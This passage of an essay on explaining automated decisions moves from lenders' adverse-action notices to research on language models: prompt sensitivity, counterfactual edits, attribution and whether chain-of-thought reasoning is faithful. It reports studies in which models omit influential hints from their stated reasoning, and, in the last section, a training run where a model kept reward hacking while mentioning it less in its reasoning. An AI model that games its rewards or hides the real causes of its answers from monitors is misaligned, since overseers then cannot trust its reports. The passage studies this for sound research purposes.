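*Feature Responsiveness Scores* found that notices of reasons often fail to support recourse, but it lists two other purposes for them: revealing that a protected characteristic influenced the prediction, and revealing errors in the data. The first is doubtful in practice, because people are poor at spotting discrimination in explanations. Correcting errors is a stronger reason to require notices. A short list of factors is well suited to this, since someone who has never missed a payment will recognize at once that "late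 payments" is wrong.

A list of reasons can also include facts that nobody can change. Barocas and colleagues point out that an explanation limited to the easiest changes could hide that a decision depended mostly on a fixed characteristic such as race, and make people believe the result was under their control. Replacing reasons with recourse would also hide the main reason the applicant was refused, which was her payment record.

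The duty affects lenders even when applicants never use the explanations they receive. A lender that must name the factors it scored has a reason to find out what they are before it adopts a model, and to avoid factors it would be embarrassed to put in a letter. This effect depends on enforcement, so the withdrawal of the CFPB's circulars may matter even though the text of the law has not changed.

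The vagueness of the rules also has some advantages, since the ECOA doesn't prescribe a formula and lenders can improve their notices without waiting for new legislation. The bank could keep its list of principal reasons and add the refused applicant's two routes to approval. One route, a clean record, could help her check the file, and the other, a combination of income and savings, would give her a goal.

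## The three questions asked of language models

Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a language model, a program that reads text and writes text in reply. For the refused applicant, its input is a three-sentence letter about her missed payments, low income and small savings. The letter has no fields for C, H and S, so anyone who wants an explanation must first decide what the features are.

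The smallest possible feature is the token, a word or piece of a word that the model takes in as one unit. A tester could also treat each sentence as a feature or, if the model answers from search results, each document. A feature could also be a stated fact, such as the missed payments, however the letter words it. This choice determines which edits count as small. Deleting "not" from "has not missed a payment" removes one word but reverses the fact, while a paraphrase can change almost every word and keep all the facts.

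A model's answer can depend on wording that carries no relevant fact. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Gemma-3-27B, one of Google's open models, was prompted to explain a short program. One function had two inputs named "max" and "min", and Gemma gave the wrong range for the function's results in 26 of 30 responses. When the inputs were renamed "a" and "b", which doesn't change what the program does, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. A tester who edited only facts about the program would have missed the effect of the input names.

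### Answers that vary between runs

A language model usually picks each word at random, according to probabilities it has computed, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A sensitivity test therefore has to compare how often each answer occurs. Suppose the bank's new model approves each kind of applicant as often as the old score would suggest. The refused applicant would then get the loan in 20% of runs. She would get it in 30% with a high income, 50% with a clean record, and 60% with both high income and high savings.

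If the tester runs each letter 30 times, the measured difference between the first two rates will typically be off by about 11 points, so the tester could easily miss the 10-point effect of income. The tester needs about 290 runs of each letter for an 80% chance of detecting that effect at the usual significance level, but only about 36 for the same chance of detecting the 30-point effect of a clean record.

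The tester could instead make the model always choose its most likely word, as Gao and colleagues did. But then an edit that raises the chance of approval from 20% to 40% has no visible effect.

Karvonen and colleagues automated the whole test. Their system, CHIVE, runs a model 30 times on each of tens of thousands of prompts, many of them from real users. A second language model picks out unexpected behavior and tries 5 to 15 edits to find its cause. The researchers count an edit as effective if it changes the rate of the behavior by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if it changes the rate by 15 or less. They leave out edits in between, so that most of the noise in 30 runs doesn't affect the labels. Each investigation costs about $1 to $2. In one, a model had turned a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt included the phrase "I'm hooked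 on being accepted". The story remained a comedy when the prompt had "I love being accepted" instead.

Other experiments insert a hint to measure its effect. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) first let a model answer a multiple-choice question. They then add "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is", followed by an option the model did not choose, and check whether the model switches. The name-swap audits of hiring and medical models work the same way, but they change a name instead of adding a hint.

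### The smallest edit that changes the answer

The recourse question for text is which small edit to the prompt would produce the desired answer. Trying every possible edit is feasible only when the edits are very small. A 200-word letter with 20 possible replacements for each word has 4,000 one-word edits and almost 8 million two-word edits. Search methods therefore concentrate on promising words. Alexis Ross, Ana Marasović and Matthew Peters introduced one such method, MiCE, in 2020. It uses gradients to find influential words, has another language model fill in replacements, and looks for the edit that changes the prediction by replacing the smallest share of the text.

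An edit that flips a prediction can reflect a quirk of wording rather than a reason for the prediction. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) therefore grades edits on whether they flip the prediction, how close they stay to the original text, and whether they change the words that people had marked as evidence.

Editing the prompt is real recourse for someone who writes the prompt and only wants a better answer. The loan applicant can't honestly change the prompt to say she has a clean record, however short that edit is. She could reword her letter, but if that worked, she would get the loan without improving as a borrower. Even honest recourse is now uncertain, because raising both her income and savings gets her the loan in only 60% of runs.

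*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven models could name an edit that would reverse their own predictions, using three small prediction tasks. In one, the model predicted from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. There were only 1,920 combinations, so the researchers could run the model on all of them and find the nearest one with the opposite prediction. They then asked the model to change the person's details so that it would have predicted the opposite, and tested its suggestion in a fresh conversation.

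When the researchers asked for any such change, an average of 97% of the models' suggestions on the income task worked. But the changes were often much larger than necessary. For house prices, OpenAI's o3 had to name a house it would value above $1.5 million, and in 46% of cases it chose the largest house available, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the success rate on the income task fell to 36%, because most of the changes were too small. Across all tasks, the models found the exact minimum 15% of the time, and no model exceeded 32% on any task.

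Random variation doesn't explain these failures. The researchers reworded the income prompt in 50 ways for one model, Llama 3.3 70B, and 91% of its failed suggestions failed with every wording. The newest model in the study dates from April 2025, so current models may do better. A user can check a suggestion by running the edited prompt a few times, but this won't show whether a smaller edit would also have worked.

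### Dividing an answer among parts of the context

Attribution for text often means finding which parts of a long context, such as a set of documents, led to the answer. One approach applies LIME's idea to sentences. It removes random sentences from the context and fits a weighted sum to the resulting probabilities of the original answer.

Take the applicant with all three advantages, whose letter has one favorable sentence about each. Suppose the bank's model treats a missing sentence as bad news. The eight versions of the letter then have the same approval rates as the eight inputs to the old formula, and the weighted sum that fits them best is

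Approval rate (%) = 15 + 30C + 20H + 20S

where each letter is 1 if the sentence is present. The weights match the Shapley values from before. Each of the eight predictions is off by 5 points, because a plain sum can't represent the interaction between income and savings.

ContextCite, which Benjamin Cohen-Wang and others introduced in 2024, applies this to contexts with many sentences. It assumes that only a few sentences matter for a given answer and pushes the other weights toward zero, so it needs far fewer runs than there are possible combinations. The researchers checked its accuracy by measuring how far the answer's probability fell when they removed the top-ranked sentences, and by testing whether the weighted sum predicted the effects of other random removals. With 32 shortened contexts, it did better than methods based on gradients, attention weights or similarity between each sentence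 and the answer.

Each shortened context takes one pass through the model, because the method only has to compute the probability of an answer that already exists. Removing the sentences of a 500-sentence document one at a time takes 500 passes and can still miss the source. If two sentences state the same fact, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both get a score of zero. Random removals sometimes take out both, and the fitted sum gives each of them half the credit. The method needs the probabilities, which some companies don't release. Without them, the tester has to estimate each probability from repeated answers, which takes many more passes.

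Gradient-based methods need much less computation. A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, and the method combines the slopes for these numbers into one score per token. This takes about as much computation as three ordinary passes, however long the document is, though Integrated Gradients repeats it for every point on its path. The drawback is that a tiny change to a token's numbers usually doesn't turn it into another word. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, note that attributions often measure this local sensitivity rather than the effect of a change that people care about.

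Both approaches also need a baseline, which is a stand-in for missing text. Deleting a sentence can leave a dangling "therefore", and replacing a token's numbers with zeros produces an input the model has never seen. Madsen and colleagues avoid both problems by training their model, Steerling-8B, to fill in blanks. During training, a blank marker replaces a random share of the tokens, so the model learns to treat the marker as missing information, and the marker can then serve as the baseline. Steerling-8B's average benchmark results were within roughly 10% of those of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. The method requires training a model this way from the start, so it can't explain the models that most people use.

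A plausible attribution is not evidence that the method works. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which attribution and other methods produced convincing explanations of networks with random weights, and recommends running every method on such a network for comparison. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

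Knowing what a model represents internally also isn't enough to predict what an edit would do. Karvonen and colleagues gave a language model a transcript of some behavior and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked whether the edit would change the behavior. They then let it use one of three tools that describe a model's internal activity in words. None of the tools improved its predictions. The descriptions usually covered both the part of the prompt under test and the behavior. But for the one tool they checked for this, the descriptions included an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

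### Stated reasons as an attribution

Many language models write out their reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer, and any of them can write an explanation on request. Both are attributions without numbers, and a sensitivity test can check them. The tester changes one thing in the input, then checks whether the answer changes and whether the stated reasons mention that thing.

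Suppose the bank's model refuses the applicant and its stated reason is her low income, but changing the sentence about missed payments would raise her chance of approval far more than changing the one about income. The explanation isn't wrong about income, but it leaves out the most influential fact.

Miles Turpin and others ran an early test of this kind in 2023. They biased GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 either by suggesting an answer in the prompt or by giving worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The suggested answers lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, and the worked examples had a smaller effect. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias. In the same year, Tamera Lanham and others edited the model's reasoning instead of the question. They cut the reasoning short, added mistakes to it or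 paraphrased it. The effect on the answers varied greatly between tasks, and on most tasks larger models' answers depended less on the written reasoning.

Later models trained to reason at length do better, but they still omit a lot. In 2025, Yanda Chen and others found that when the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Zaman and Srivastava tested three small models with three kinds of hint: the professor's opinion, an answer hidden in the prompt's metadata, and black squares that marked the right option in earlier examples. In every combination of model, hint and data set, at least 80% of the explanations omitted the hint. With two larger models, the lowest rate was 65%.

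Those percentages come from using another language model to judge whether each explanation mentions the hint. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. The two kinds of error nearly cancel in the total, so a reported rate of 20% would correspond to a true rate of 20% × 0.36/0.31, or about 23%. The judge is therefore more useful for estimating overall rates than for deciding whether a particular explanation mentions the hint.

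The result also depends on which text the tester reads. In a keyword analysis, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that 87.5% of the models' preliminary reasoning acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers that followed. A user who sees only the answer would get a different account of its causes than a developer who can read both. Keywords are a generous standard, though, because a model can mention a hint without acknowledging that it affected the answer.

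### Whether an omission makes the explanation false

Zaman and Srivastava object that tests of this kind confuse an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one, which misrepresents how the model reached its answer. A few sentences can't describe everything that happens in a large network, just as a doctor explaining a diagnosis leaves out most of what influenced it. The model may therefore leave out a hint because it had little influence or was too ordinary to mention.

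Hint tests partly answer this objection by counting only cases where the answer switched to the hinted one, which suggests that the hint mattered. But if answers vary between runs, some of these switches are coincidences. Suppose a model gives a certain wrong answer in 20% of runs without the hint and 80% with it. About a quarter of the hinted runs with that answer would probably have had it anyway, so even perfectly accurate reasoning would include the hint as a cause in only about 75% of them.

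Zaman and Srivastava propose asking for many explanations and checking whether at least one mentions the hint. If each explanation mentions it with probability p, the chance that at least one of k does so is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With 16 explanations and the professor's hint, Gemma-3-4B reached nearly 90%, while the other two small models stayed below 50%. Extra explanations made little difference for the metadata and the black squares. The researchers conclude that many omissions of the professor's opinion resulted from incompleteness.

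I find this only partly convincing. If each explanation has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, whatever the question, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentions it is about 90%. The result is therefore compatible with a model that rarely mentions the hint, and a user normally reads only one explanation. Zaman and Srivastava reply that if mentions were random, the rate would have risen for every kind of hint. But it would stay nearly flat for any hint whose probability of being mentioned is close to zero.

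Their other test looks at whether the reasoning carries the hint's influence even when it doesn't mention the hint. They take the reasoning that a model wrote with the hint present, attach it to the question without the hint, and measure

Indirect effect = P(hinted answer, with that reasoning) − P(hinted answer, with the original reasoning)

For the professor's hint, this was reliably above zero for all three small models on all three data sets, so the reasoning did affect the answer. In another test, replacing all the reasoning with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of the supposedly unfaithful cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one.

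These results show that the reasoning affects the answer, but it may still be a poor basis for oversight. Reasoning that steers the answer toward a professor's suggestion without mentioning the professor misleads the reader about where the answer came from. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work that separates faithfulness from monitorability because a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it omits key factors. Whether an omission matters also depends on what is missing. A professor's opinion may be unremarkable, but an answer key hidden in the metadata is not, and the models hardly ever mentioned the answer key.

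### Judging explanations by the predictions they allow

Another way to deal with harmless omissions is to test whether the explanation helps a reader predict the model's other answers, rather than whether it contains a particular word. Leaving out something obvious then doesn't count against the explanation, because the reader would have assumed it anyway. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models this way, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They argue that hint tests become less informative as models improve, because stronger models fall for fewer hints and so leave fewer cases to examine.

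Each model answered a question about a case, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer for a second, similar case, once with the explanation and once without. The second case came from the same real data set and differed in at most two features, so the test could include interactions and avoided most impossible combinations. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieved:

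Gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the explanation has achieved a third of the possible gain. The models' explanations achieved between 11% and 37% of the possible gain, raising the accuracy of predictions by about 4 to 11 percentage points. Explanations from other models that gave the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanation of itself contains some information that an outside observer lacks.

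All five predictors were wrong after reading 5% to 15% of the explanations. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. With the men and women swapped, it chose to swerve. The two choices together are better evidence about its reasons than either explanation.

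In the income data, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as likely when the second person had a different education level, but no more likely when race or sex differed. In these cases at least, the models seem to have been worse at describing how they used the relevant facts than at reporting bias.

Karvonen and colleagues turned this kind of prediction into a training method, using results from CHIVE to train models to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change their own behavior. The models got better at this on new kinds of prompts and on hint tests, but training them to write open-ended explanations had mixed results. The researchers also cite as a warning an earlier method that taught models to acknowledge hints, which improved results by 35 percentage points on hint tests but only 2 on more general questions. A model can evidently learn to mention planted hints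 without becoming much better at explaining anything else.

### What happens when training penalizes the reasoning

Training can also make stated reasons less complete. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google accidentally let a penalty for reward hacking apply to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high grade on a training task without doing what was intended, for example by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. The share of reward hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the beginning of training to 36.4% by the end.

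Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features that indicate hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. If those features track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. The penalty had taught the model to mention shortcuts less often, but the model kept taking them.

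This was one small training run and not part of any model that Google released. Google also examined a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from the grading process. There the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause of the drop in mentions. It is unlikely that the model found shortcuts too unremarkable to mention, because it had mentioned nearly nine in ten of them when training began. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Without the separate evidence from the solutions, a developer who read only the reasoning would have seen fewer mentions of hacking and could have concluded that the penalty had worked.
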